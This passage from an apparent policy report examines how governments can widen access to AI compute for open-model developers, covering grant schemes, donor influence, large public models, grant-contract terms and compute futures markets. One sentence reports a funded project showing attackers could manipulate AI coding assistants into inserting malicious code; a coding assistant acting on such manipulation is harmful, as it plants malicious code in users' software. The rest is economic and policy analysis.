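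Chip time that the government has bought in advance seems clearly better than cash for a large training run. But a small team adapting an existing model may benefit more from a few months' wages than from another 10,000 GPU-hours, so a good scheme would let applicants ask for a mix of chip time and cash.

### Unused time and missing staff

Operators rarely know how much of the computing time they give away is put to useful work. Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed people at seven British organisations, including the operators of national computers and the government department responsible for AIRR. They found that the records show how long users reserved chips but not whether the chips were running anything. A user who reserves eight chips and runs a program on only one is recorded as using all eight.

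Users also have good reasons to reserve more computing time than they use. Many systems stop a job when its reserved time runs out, which can waste days of work, so people request extra time. Someone developing software interactively may hold a chip all afternoon but use it for only a few minutes.

DiRAC, a British computing service for physicists and astronomers, has tried to limit wasted computing time. Its grants expire every quarter if nobody uses them, and it reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their time and large ones that use less than 80%. But strict deadlines can encourage waste, since a team that is about to lose its hours may run pointless jobs to avoid a record of underuse. They are also hard on beginners, who can't yet judge how long their work will take.

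Other grants go unused because the recipient's employer hasn't given permission. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes how its author, a scientist, won a 25-person workspace for a commercial AI model. Her university required a review even of free AI tools. She requested one and received an automatic ticket, but no answer within 18 days or by the time she published. This is a single case, told by the person affected, and it involves a company's programme, not a public computer. But the provider would have counted the award as a success even though her university had not approved the planned work.

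The shortage of skilled staff also limits schemes. Zachariadis and colleagues call manual review, not hardware, the main limit on growth. Operators told them that a round of reviews takes 60 to 100 person-hours and that decisions can take months. Small or exploratory requests could go through a quicker check, as they already do under NAIRR's start-up grants and AIRR's Gateway route.

Once users are awarded computing time, they need people who can move software to an unfamiliar machine and work out why a job has crashed. Newcomers without such colleagues get the least from free chip time. In June 2025 NSF paid the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) to give 30 NAIRR projects extra help, and the regional hubs will spend much of their federal money on support staff. The 30 people who want to train a large open model would need less help because they already have the skills.

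### Donors who sell the same service

NAIRR relies on donations from companies that also sell computing. Microsoft promised $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. Voltage Park, a neocloud, gave a million H100 hours, worth about $2.7 million at October's price. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) presents the gift as a way to widen access. It may well do that, but it also introduces researchers to the company's service. Credits are especially effective advertising because a laboratory that builds its software around one company's cloud will find it easier to stay when the credits run out.

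Donors also influence what research gets done. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and social effects, while Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. These subjects are useful, but a research council would normally decide for itself which subjects to support.

The committee that matches NAIRR projects to machines has a representative from every supplier, including the donors, because suppliers know what their systems can do. But an open developer might not want Microsoft or OpenAI to read its plans. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can have their proposals hidden from the companies. A team that runs out of computing time has to apply for more, and according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the supplier decides whether to grant it. A team using a donated cloud may therefore have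 to ask a competitor for more time.

Donations can also stop. In September 2025 NAIRR listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, AWS and Google Cloud as "On Pause", and it still listed them that way the following January. Nvidia's $24 million of computing, which was more than Microsoft's whole gift, had come through DGX Cloud. Neither list gives a reason for the pauses. The donors may have used up what they had promised. The chip shortage could also be a cause, but rents had barely begun to rise by September.

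Without donors, NAIRR would have had far fewer chips, and taxpayers would have had to pay for the replacements. The sensible precaution is to use donations as an extra and ensure that no project needing computing power for several years depends on them. The government could also ask donors for a fixed number of GPU-hours over a fixed period and let independent reviewers choose the projects. Such a pledge would be easier to value than most of the Genesis Mission's $2.4 billion.

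### What would count as success?

Most programmes report how much computing they have given away. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, and describes some of the projects. One team trained a model to recognise crop pests from 134 million captioned images. Another showed that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code. A third is building a service that lets researchers study what happens inside large language models.

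These are worthwhile projects, and NSF says that many teams could not easily have done them otherwise. That may be true, but a list of good projects can't show it, because reviewers choose strong teams, and strong teams often get chips elsewhere. Lavinda examined ten programmes that give researchers access to AI, including NAIRR, and found that seven published no measure of use or results.

Some better measures would be cheap. Lavinda suggests reporting how many recipients ever start work, how long they take to start, and whether the work is still going after 90 days. Zachariadis and colleagues propose that British computers record the time each job requests and the resources it actually uses, which would cost about £140,000 to set up. They could not get existing British job records on workable terms for their own study. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), Stinckwich, Wong and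 colleagues at the United Nations University recommend that funders consider reported outcomes when deciding whether to renew support.

To measure the chips' effect, a government would have to compare similar teams that did and did not get them. AIRR has already made such a comparison possible, perhaps unintentionally. StartupMag reports that in AIRR's Innovator route, the best applications had priority and some middle-tier applications could receive computing time partly by lottery. Teams that won and lost the lottery should be alike on average, so later differences between them would mostly be due to the grant.

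UKRI could follow winning and losing applicants for two years and ask whether they released a model, whether anyone else used it, and whether the losing applicants found chips elsewhere. If most of the losing applicants trained their models anyway, the scheme mainly saved the winners money. For open models, UKRI would also have to count the benefits to people outside the team, such as other developers' adaptations, because those benefits are the reason for subsidising openness.

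The difficulty is the small number of projects. The Innovator route had 2 million GPU-hours to give, enough for 13 to 40 projects, and only some of these would have gone through the lottery. Suppose that 30% of teams release a model without a grant and 50% do with one. A study would need about 93 lottery winners and 93 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. AIRR would have to combine many rounds to reach that number. NAIRR, which has about 360 new users a year, could reach it much sooner if it held a lottery among the applications its reviewers find hardest to tell apart.

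## Public backing for a few large open models

A government that wants a strong open model could give most of its computing power to one team, or a few, on condition that they publish the models they train. Dividing that computing power among a thousand research grants can support many useful projects without producing a strong open model.

### One budget, divided four ways

The 10,000 H100s that ATOM proposes for a lab cost about $240 million a year to rent. A government with that budget could give the whole cluster to one team or divide it equally among as many as 1,000 groups.

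| Teams | H100s each | GPU-hours each | FLOP each | What each could train from scratch in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 87.6 million | 1.3 × 10^26 | A model with ten times DeepSeek-V3's compute, with two-thirds of the hours left for experiments |
| 10 | 1,000 | 8.8 million | 1.3 × 10^25 | A model like DeepSeek-V3, with two-thirds of the hours left |
| 100 | 100 | 876,000 | 1.3 × 10^24 | A model like Trinity Large, with nothing left |
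| 1,000 | 10 | 87,600 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 8 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, with nothing left |

A group with ten chips would need the whole year to train its small model. If the groups took turns using the full cluster, each would use up its share in under nine hours. But each would still get the same number of operations, leaving none for testing ideas before training.

A group can do much more with ten chips if it starts from an existing model. An eight-chip server provides about 70,000 GPU-hours a year and can hold Trinity Large, so a group could study the model's internal workings or adapt it for a hospital. Two groups that pooled their shares could repeat the training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1. A single lab would not try as many ideas as 1,000 groups, however many chips it had.

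But all these groups depend on someone else releasing a good model. Nathan Lambert, who started ATOM, worried in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that academics could end up with plenty of compute but only outdated models to study. Each kind of funding therefore makes the other more useful. A tenth of the $240 million would give 125 groups an eight-chip server for a year and leave the lab with 9,000 chips.

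### Choosing a team

Lambert thinks small grants like NAIRR's are crucial for research but won't produce leading models. The arithmetic and Europe's experience both support his view for models trained from scratch. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams used public supercomputers to build separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian. The models worked in their languages, but no team had enough compute for a frontier model.

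Concentrated funding makes a bad choice much more expensive. If one of 1,000 groups fails, the government loses $240,000, but if its only lab fails, it loses the whole investment. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* criticizes a recent European Union contest on these grounds, because it chose a single consortium and has no fallback. Lambert wants several labs, partly for this reason. They could also learn from one another without any growing so large that it slowed down. But two labs of the size he wants would cost $480 million a year.

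A cheaper precaution is to start with several teams and drop the weaker ones. SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, is doing this with €125 million. SPRIND (2026) announced in July that ten teams from five countries had begun work. Each can get up to €3 million in the first stage. Up to six teams then get €8 million each, and up to three of those get another €15.5 million each, according to SPRIND's call for applications. A team funded through all three stages can receive up to €26.5 million, about a fifth of the budget, and much of the rest is spent on finding out which teams to keep funding.

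The value of such trials depends on how well officials could choose without them. If officials have an even chance of picking a capable team at the start, then on average $120 million of a $240 million budget goes to a capable team. Spending $48 million on trials first leaves $192 million for the winner. The trials are worthwhile if they raise the chance of a good choice above 62.5%, since 62.5% of $192 million is also $120 million. That seems achievable, although a small trial may not show which team can manage 10,000 chips, and the leading models keep improving while it runs.

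South Korea also runs its national programme as a knockout contest. The government chose five teams in August 2025 and dropped two of them, Naver Cloud and NC AI, the following January. The contest was for models that Koreans had trained from scratch, but Naver had used part of a Chinese open model. The other three teams, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, had by then released open-weight models with 100 to 519 billion parameters. The from-scratch rule gives South Korea more control over its models, but it gives up one of the main benefits of openness, not having to repeat work that others have published.

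Japan has spread its support more widely. Its GENIAC programme, which began in 2024, subsidises computing power for dozens of projects, including some by companies that sell their models. Japan's National Institute of Informatics has also used public money to train a fully open model with 172 billion parameters.

Some people doubt that governments can run such projects well. Tan and colleagues take this doubt seriously but reply that public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. Those examples show that governments can manage difficult technical projects, but none had to compete with companies that gave away a better version every few months.

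### What public computers have produced

The first big test of public backing was BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that BigScience, led by Hugging Face, trained in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Training took about 1.1 million GPU-hours on A100 chips, and the organisers valued the French grant at around €3 million. They published the weights and code under a licence that allows most uses but forbids some harmful ones.

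BLOOM was soon out of date, partly because of bad luck. BigScience trained it on about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter. In the month training began, Hoffmann and colleagues published their finding that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. With the same computation, BigScience could have trained a model a third of the size on three times as much text. Meta's first Llama models, which used far more text per parameter, came out seven months after BLOOM, and many developers built on those instead.

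BLOOM also lacked a plan for getting people to use it. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, mentions that BLOOM was trained with public compute but still faced a "major hurdle" in deployment.

Switzerland used much more compute for Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters that two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main training run lasted about three months and took over 6 million GPU-hours. It used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 H100-generation Nvidia chips in Alps, the centre's supercomputer. Renting H100s for that many GPU-hours would cost about $16 million at October's price.

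The Apertus team received its computing power as a grant from a Swiss supercomputing centre and didn't have to rent any, according to the model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025). *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, traces the decision to build the model to the launch of the Alps supercomputer. Because Switzerland already had the computer, it could start quickly. A country without one would have to rent computing power or spend years building a supercomputer first.

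A scientific supercomputer needs a lot of work before it can train a large model. The usual rule predicts about 4.4 million H100-hours to train Apertus on some 15 trillion tokens, but the run took at least a third longer. Coles and colleagues describe storage that couldn't deliver text steadily and runs whose speed varied from day to day. Preparing the text slowed the storage system for other scientists. When users checked which websites had opted out of AI training, their requests looked like a cyberattack to internet providers, who might have cut off the whole centre. Engineers from the centre, Nvidia and HPE, the computer's manufacturer, helped solve these problems. A team that receives only GPU-hours from its government will probably also need such engineers.

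On standard tests, the Apertus base model was about level with Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released fourteen months earlier. The main advantage of Apertus is that outsiders can inspect how its developers chose the data and can reuse their training code.

Ai2 achieves the same openness with less compute. Its largest Olmo 3 model took less than a quarter of the GPU-hours that Apertus did. Ai2 won $152 million from NSF and Nvidia for five years. If it spent all of it on chips, it could keep about 1,270 H100s running over that time, roughly an eighth of ATOM's target.

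These models have far fewer users than Meta's. In late January 2026, Tan and colleagues counted 170,000 monthly downloads for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 6 million for Llama 3.1 8B. Download counts are unreliable, but that is unlikely to explain a 35-fold difference. But CLAP, a model that connects sounds with text, had 14 million. LAION, a German non-profit, trained it with the help of public supercomputers. Models like CLAP are much smaller than a leading language model, and LAION chose an area where companies had released little. A government that cares most about how widely models are used may get more for its money by funding small models in such areas.

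### Europe's bet on a single winner

The European Union shares its supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body with member states. Reuters' *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity* reports that EuroHPC has a budget of €8.2 billion through 2027 and has set up 19 "AI Factories" around 12 supercomputers. These centres give companies and researchers computing time and technical help. In August 2026 EuroHPC was turning applicants away because it lacked capacity.

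The EU's first contest for large models split €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours among four companies chosen from 94 applicants, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. A fifth company later received 800,000 GPU-hours. Each had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. One of the four, the Latvian firm Tilde, produced TildeOpen, an open model of that size for European languages.

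OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, has received more computing time. Tan and colleagues put its allocation at over 10 million GPU-hours, but the hours are split across four supercomputers with different chips, so the team can't simply combine them for one training run. The consortium has published a model with 9 billion parameters, and its website describes a training run for a model with 32 billion. Tan and colleagues, some of whom work on the project, call the quality of its models so far unremarkable compared with Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi.

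In February 2026 the EU switched to a single winner, with the Frontier AI Grand Challenge offering one team up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing power for a year. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), a company had to lead the team, and the team needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters. The new model must have at least 400 billion parameters, and the European Commission wants it to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks.

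The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced on 19 June that the winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Its model will cover all 24 official EU languages. Domyn has experience at this scale, and heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists earlier Domyn models with 263 and 355 billion parameters. By August Domyn was training on EuroHPC's computers, and its founder has promised a finished model within a year.

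The EU hasn't stated the prize in GPU-hours, but it can be roughly estimated. Germany's Jupiter, the largest EuroHPC machine, has about 24,000 chips of the H100's generation. If the whole network is equivalent to 40,000 H100s, 2.5% of it is 1,000 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours in a year. That would cost $24 million to rent and is enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 three times. EuroHPC could instead have given 20,000 GPU-hours each to about 440 of the applicants it turned away.

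DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, so a model like it would be far from the frontier in 2027. Building a model closer to the frontier is hard. The French company Mistral borrowed $830 million in early 2026 for a data centre with 13,800 Nvidia chips, AI Central reports. In October its new trillion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4, was the best from outside the United States and China but scored below open models from four Chinese companies (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). EUROPA's public grant alone is unlikely to buy a better model.

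CzechCrunch's *Bude mít Evropa svůj ChatGPT?* reports that Domyn has also raised $1.1 billion, nine-tenths of it debt, for its own computer with around 6,000 chips. Over a year, those chips would provide at least six times as many hours of computing as the grant is estimated to provide. If Domyn uses them for EUROPA, the model has a much better chance. But in that case Domyn might have trained a similar model without public help, and the grant's main effect would be to let Europeans download it.

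Two larger plans are at an early stage. One is the EU's plan for seven AI "gigafactories", for which it invited bids in July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The Commission's original idea was for each to have about 100,000 advanced chips. At that size, reserving a tenth of one gigafactory for open developers would meet ATOM's target.

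The other plan is a non-profit research lab called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced it on 2 December. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that seven countries are considering giving it 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, enough to keep 11,400 chips busy and slightly more than ATOM calls for. Companies including AMD have promised another €800 million in money, chip time and engineering help. But the founders haven't said which machines will supply the hours or whether the lab can use thousands of chips together. The lab also plans to study physical simulation and new training methods, so it may never release a large language model. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027.

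### Running and maintaining the models

Tan and colleagues think governments focus too much on training, and want public money to cover inference, post-training and data as well. They point to the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that pools donated computing power from several countries and lets people use Apertus for free. The National Deep Inference Fabric similarly lets American researchers study the internal workings of large open models without hosting them.

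Hosting a public model needn't cost much. If a million people each used 10,000 tokens of Apertus a day, the service would need about 160 H100s on average, assuming they ran at 10% of their peak speed. That would cost $3.9 million a year, which would add up to the cost of training in about four years. Trinity Large would cost less than a fifth as much to host, because it activates far fewer parameters for each token than Apertus, which uses all 70 billion. A government that plans to offer a model to the public should therefore consider hosting costs before the team settles on a design.

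Free hosting also helps companies that build products on open models. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta would benefit, because cheaper inference leaves more profit for whoever sells the application. A government could limit this benefit by giving individuals, schools and researchers a free daily allowance while charging companies the full cost.

The software that runs open models also needs funding. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) examines llama.cpp, a free program that lets people run models on ordinary computers. Its developers' company, ggml.ai, started with investors' money, but this couldn't pay for full-time maintenance indefinitely, and another company eventually took over ggml.ai. The paper argues that governments should fund such maintenance as they fund chips. France has already committed €32 million to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and related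 tools, according to Sieker and colleagues. A few million dollars a year for maintainers would add little to a $240 million budget and would help users of every open model.

Stinckwich and colleagues want funders, before renewing support for a model, to ask how many people it reaches, who has adapted it, what it costs, what harm it has done and who maintains it. The funders of BLOOM and Olmo would learn more from those answers than from benchmark scores.

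### Can public budgets keep pace?

Sieker and colleagues want governments to guarantee that at least one fully open model stays close in capability to the best closed ones. They call it a "capstone model" because developers could build smaller and more specialised models on it. They care more about its openness than its nationality, so a German government that took their advice could help pay for Olmo, an American model. That would be cheaper than developing a new model, but governments that want national control of AI are unlikely to do it.

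The same paper warns that new models quickly become obsolete and advises governments not to race companies to build the largest. Following that advice makes it hard to stay near the frontier, because frontier labs keep buying more chips. If OpenAI meets its plans for 2027, its compute will grow about 3.3-fold a year. If the price of compute fell by 30% a year, a public lab that started with $240 million would have to increase its budget 2.3-fold every year to grow as fast. It would need about $550 million in the second year and $6.8 billion in the fifth. EuroHPC's budget for several years, covering every field of science, is not much larger than that fifth-year amount.

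With a flat budget, the public lab would fall behind, but perhaps more slowly than expected. Falling prices would let it buy about 1.4 times as much compute each year. If both labs also became six times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow 8.6-fold at the public lab and 20-fold at the frontier lab. The frontier lab would need about 3.4 months to grow by the ratio between those two rates, so the public lab would fall about 3.4 months further behind each year, or nearly five if prices didn't fall. At 3.4 months a year, a lab that started six months behind would be about 16 months behind after three years.

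This calculation treats progress as depending only on compute and efficiency. The public lab might do better by copying what others publish, or worse because frontier labs keep their best methods secret. But a flat budget probably can't keep a model near the frontier for long. Chinese companies have stayed within months of it by raising their spending.

A fully open model that is a year or two behind costs much less. If efficiency improved sixfold in a year, a team could match Apertus a year later with about a million GPU-hours, or $2.7 million of chip time. For $30–50 million a year, a government could fund a team of fifty, its experiments and a new model every year. Researchers, schools and hospitals would get a model they could inspect and adapt, which companies that release only weights don't offer. Such a model would do little to hold down the price of the newest models, so a government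 that wanted to do that would need the larger and rapidly growing budget.

### What a grant contract should require

A government's contract with the team it chooses determines what that team must release. If the contract requires only that "results must be open", a company could publish a paper with its test scores and withhold the weights, data and code, so nobody else could run or reproduce the model.

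The EU's first contest for public computing time required winners to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, according to CORDIS. A company that published its findings could keep its model private after using 2 million public GPU-hours. If it released the model instead, a start-up would still have needed permission to build a product on it.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is stricter, but its published terms require "open weights and architecture" without mentioning training data or code. The Commission calls the planned model open-source, yet EUROPA could meet those terms with a release that falls short of the Open Source Initiative's definition. OpenEuroLLM promises more, including data, documentation and the code for training and testing. EFAI hasn't set its licences yet, so its founders can still follow OpenEuroLLM's better example.

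| Term | Wording with a loophole | Wording that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | "An open licence" | Anyone may use, change and share the model for any purpose, and the developer can't withdraw permission |
| Data | "Information about the data" | The data itself where the law allows, and otherwise a full list of sources and the code that filtered them |
| Code | "Open architecture" | All code and settings for training, post-training and testing |
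| Timing | "After the project ends" | Within 30 days of passing safety tests |
| Hosting | No mention | Weights, data and saved intermediate versions stay online for at least five years |

The data term is the hardest to write because a developer may have the right to train on a text but not to republish it. With a list of sources and the filtering code, outsiders can rebuild most of the dataset, although some web pages will have changed or disappeared. The release date also matters because models become outdated quickly. If a developer sells access for a year before releasing the weights, the model the public paid for will be a year old when it is released. Safety tests may justify a delay, but independent evaluators should decide that, since the developer could profit from waiting.

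A funder can also check whether a release is reproducible by paying another team to train a small model with the published code and data. If that team cannot complete the training, the developer has left something out. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 7,000 GPU-hours and costs $19,000, roughly a thousandth of the cost of renting GPUs for Apertus's main run.

A government can't take back chip time once a developer has used it. The funder should therefore release the hours in stages, and the developer should deposit its code, data list and latest weights before each new stage. The funder would then have something to publish if the developer went bankrupt or a new owner lost interest in openness. In April 2026, for example, the Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, one of Europe's best-known AI companies, and AI Central asks whether Aleph Alpha's commitments to European independence will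 survive.

Strict openness requirements may put off the strongest applicants. A university or a non-profit like Ai2 already wants to publish everything, but a company with a billion dollars and its own chips may be unwilling to reveal its data and methods for a grant worth $24 million. A government could offer such a company more compute in return for full openness, or give it a smaller grant and require only open weights.

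## Market rules that would widen access to private computing

Governments can also change how private companies sell chip time, which costs taxpayers less than buying it. No single rule would solve every problem facing the 30 people who want 2,048 chips for a month. Prices are unpredictable, contracts are far too long, the group has little credit, and some of the cloud companies they ask have a stake in a competitor.

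### Spot and forward markets

In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed to help start-ups and academics get large-scale compute by "improving the financial market for compute". The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said that buyers often had to sign long contracts with hyperscalers, and noted that other commodities have spot and forward markets. On a spot market, people buy at today's price for immediate use. In a forward contract, a buyer and a seller agree today on the price of a later sale. The proposal appears among the plan's measures for open models, but it would apply equally to a start-up that keeps its model private. The plan named several agencies to work on the idea but set no budget or deadline.

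Interconnects noted that a start-up or laboratory wanting 1,000 GPUs often had to commit for two or three years to get a low price. A good spot market would let such a customer sell the months it didn't need. By early 2026, SemiAnalysis had heard of renters who divided up their clusters and sublet them. A government could encourage this by giving customers a legal right to sublet reserved chips. If the original customer still owed the rent, the cloud company and its lenders would lose little. But in a shortage customers hold on to their chips, so a right to sublet would produce few offers.

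### A forward contract for one training run

Suppose that in October 2025 the 30 people plan to train their model the following March. They need 2,048 H100s for 33 days, or 1.62 million GPU-hours. The going rate is $1.70 an hour, and they agree on a forward price of $1.80. (These are rates for one-year contracts. Assume for now that a single month costs the same per hour.)

Most contracts of this kind would settle in cash, so nobody delivers any chips. In March the two sides compare the market price with $1.80, and one pays the other the difference.

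| Market price in March | Rent paid to the cloud company | Forward contract | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | $3.81 million | Team receives $0.89 million | $2.92 million |
| $1.80 | $2.92 million | No payment | $2.92 million |
| $1.40 | $2.27 million | Team pays $0.65 million | $2.92 million |

The price did rise to $2.35, so the contract would have paid the team $890,000. But chips were sold out in March 2026, so the team might still have had nowhere to train.

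If the forward contract required a cloud company to deliver the chips, the team would get its cluster, but some other customer would go without, because the contract adds no chips to the world's supply. The cloud company would also have to trust, in October, that a team of 30 with a little investor funding could pay almost $3 million in March. It would probably ask for a deposit or a guarantor, as it does now.

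Hedging can even use up a small team's credit. Futures are standardised forward contracts traded on exchanges, which normally require traders to put down a deposit and cover losses as prices move. If the price fell to $1.40 in January, the team would owe about $650,000 two months before it started training. It would get the money back through cheaper rent, but only if it had enough money to last until March.

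The hedge also depends on how closely its price index follows the price the team will pay. The team wants to rent for one month, and prices for short rentals can move quite differently from one-year rates. If a single month cost $3.20 an hour in March while the one-year rate was $2.35, the team would pay $4.3 million after its gain on the contract, nearly 50% more than it had planned. Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis saw customers competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s on Amazon's cloud, several times the rate on longer contracts.

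Brett Harrison, whose company Architect wants to open an exchange for these contracts, argued on LinkedIn that a hedge only has to remove enough risk to be worth its cost (Markets Media, *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age*, 2026). That is fair for a large company that rents all year, because the hedge's errors partly cancel out from month to month. A team that trains one model is exposed to a single month's error, with no other months to offset it.

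### Could futures lead to more chips?

The best case for compute futures is that they could make it easier for neoclouds, the companies that own the chips, to offer short rentals. Neoclouds demand long contracts largely because their lenders want to know that the rent will keep coming. A neocloud that could sell futures for the next three years would have some protection if rents fell, so its lender might worry less about renting to the 30 people for a month. Cheaper loans would also let it buy more chips. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) reports that Don Wilson, who runs the trading firm DRW, expects hedging to lower the cost of capital. Wilson has a financial interest in these futures, because DRW backs Silicon Data, whose price indices some of them would use.

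Futures protect a neocloud against low prices but not against idle chips. Suppose it sells futures at $2.20 an hour and the price drops to $1.50. The futures pay 70 cents an hour, so the neocloud still gets $2.20 if its chips are rented out but only 70 cents if they stand idle. A lender would therefore still prefer a tenant like Meta. Carmen Li, Silicon Data's founder, similarly concedes in 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026) that futures can't fix weak demand or badly chosen investments.

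### Which contracts exist

The first compute futures on an EU-regulated venue began trading on 3 December 2026. They cover four Nvidia chips and settle in cash against indices from Compute Desk (2026), which suggests that an AI company could use them to hedge a training run before it books any chips. Only professional traders admitted as members can trade, so the 30 people would need a broker or bank to act for them. The indices are estimates of the American rent for a year of reserved capacity, according to *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026). The futures therefore suit a lender better than somebody who wants chips for a month.

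American exchanges are still waiting for approval to list compute futures. CME, the largest of them, planned to start on 5 October with contracts for 730 GPU-hours each, or one chip for a month. It would list them for 36 months ahead (CME Group, 2026). The 30 people would need about 2,200 of these contracts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, has twice extended its review. The new end date is 8 January 2027 (*Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue*, 2026). 金融界 reports that CME accepted the second delay on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime.

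| Venue | Contract | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PM MTF (Cyprus) | Quarterly futures on H100, H200, B200 and B300 rents | Trading since 3 December |
| CME | Monthly futures on H100 and B200 rents | Under CFTC review |
| Intercontinental Exchange | Futures on an index from Ornn | Announced in May |
| Architect's American Innovation Exchange | Futures, later options, with a way to take delivery of chips | Announced, needs approval |
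| Nodal Exchange | Futures on Compute Desk's indices | Announced in September |
| Kalshi, Polymarket | Bets on whether average rents will pass a given level | Trading |

Architect's plan is the most interesting for a small developer, because a customer could exchange a futures position for real GPU capacity. But cloud companies would have to agree to deliver that capacity, and they have little reason to do so while they can choose their customers.

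The betting markets are tiny. Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*, cites the research firm Allium's count of $4.4 million of trading in GPU rents on Kalshi up to late July. One hedge for the 30 people would have equaled about two-thirds of that total. Two days before a contract closed, its price was typically still about 10% off the final result. Some commodities never get a working futures market. Roberts gives the example of California almonds, for which an exchange attracted too few speculators and could not settle on a standard product.

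The CFTC has good reasons to hesitate. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the agency said that most compute is sold in private deals and that a few dominant companies may have a lot of power over prices. Suppose a cloud company holds futures on 10 million GPU-hours and raises its posted rates enough to push the index up ten cents. It would make $1 million on the futures, and customers whose rent is tied to the index would pay more. The CFTC also asked whether futures might change which buyers the cloud companies choose to serve.

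Compute Desk's chief executive, Andrawes Bahou, warned the regulator that traders would probably manipulate indices based on short-term rentals, because so few trades go into them. Bahou sells a competing index based on longer contracts, but the warning seems right. This is a problem for small developers, because the short-term rentals they need are the hardest to turn into a trustworthy index.

Predictable prices would benefit all small buyers, though perhaps open developers a little more than others. A team that gives its model away has to absorb higher rental prices, which a company selling access to its model can pass on to customers. Public funders with fixed budgets could also use these contracts to lock in a price for next year's GPU-hours, and with a government's credit they wouldn't struggle to pay the deposit.

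### Pooled buying

A pool helps people who can't commit to a long contract or lack the credit to sign one. Someone with money signs a long contract for a large cluster and rents it out to them for short periods.

A one-year, $42 million contract for 2,048 H100s allows eleven 33-day runs. If eleven teams each take one, each pays $3.8 million. If only eight do, either each pays $5.3 million or the organiser keeps the price at $3.8 million and loses $11.5 million. The arrangement moves the risk of empty months to someone who can bear it.

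Venture investors have provided computing power to companies they partly own. In 2023 Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up the Andromeda Cluster, with 2,512 H100s, for start-ups they had backed. Andreessen Horowitz started a similar programme called Oxygen, and Y Combinator now also has a cluster for its companies. A start-up that releases its models can use such a cluster if it has the right investor, but a non-profit like Ai2 has no shares to sell, and a university group isn't looking for an investor. Access therefore depends on expected profit, where open developers tend to be weakest.

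National Compute, a new American company, wants to run a much larger pool that anyone can join. According to a Politico report relayed by Antena 3, the pool would combine capacity from several suppliers and include Nvidia, AMD and Google chips. Customers could buy time as they need it or reserve capacity for bigger projects, and would pay only for what they use. The backers include chip makers, the cloud companies Vultr and Crusoe, and several universities. The money comes from venture capital and institutions such as pension funds.

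The company aims for 2 gigawatts by 2030, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and has 750 megawatts allocated so far. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts supports about 24,000 GB300 chips, so 750 megawatts would support about 360,000. It is unclear how many chips are running, or who has priority when several customers want them at once. Co-founder Anjney Midha says there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, but 2 gigawatts would be enough for about 96 labs with 10,000 GB300s each.

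A grid also can't turn scattered chips into one training cluster. National Compute could help the 30 people only if one of its suppliers set aside 2,048 chips in one place. Its smaller groups of chips would suit post-training or running a finished model.

So far National Compute has aimed its offers at the public sector. It planned to give the Genesis Mission $100 million in compute credits. Each public-sector user gets $100, enough for about 36 hours on one H100 at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour. MeriTalk's list of Genesis donors doesn't include National Compute, but it does include $100 million from AMP, which may be the same gift.

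A government could widen access by agreeing to cover a pool's losses on unfilled months. In the example above, if three of the eleven places were unfilled, the guarantee would cost $11.5 million, or about $1.4 million for each of the eight teams that trained a model. Paying for all eight runs would cost $31 million. If every place were filled, the guarantee would cost nothing. If the government covered the whole loss, the organiser might stop looking for customers, so it should cover only part.

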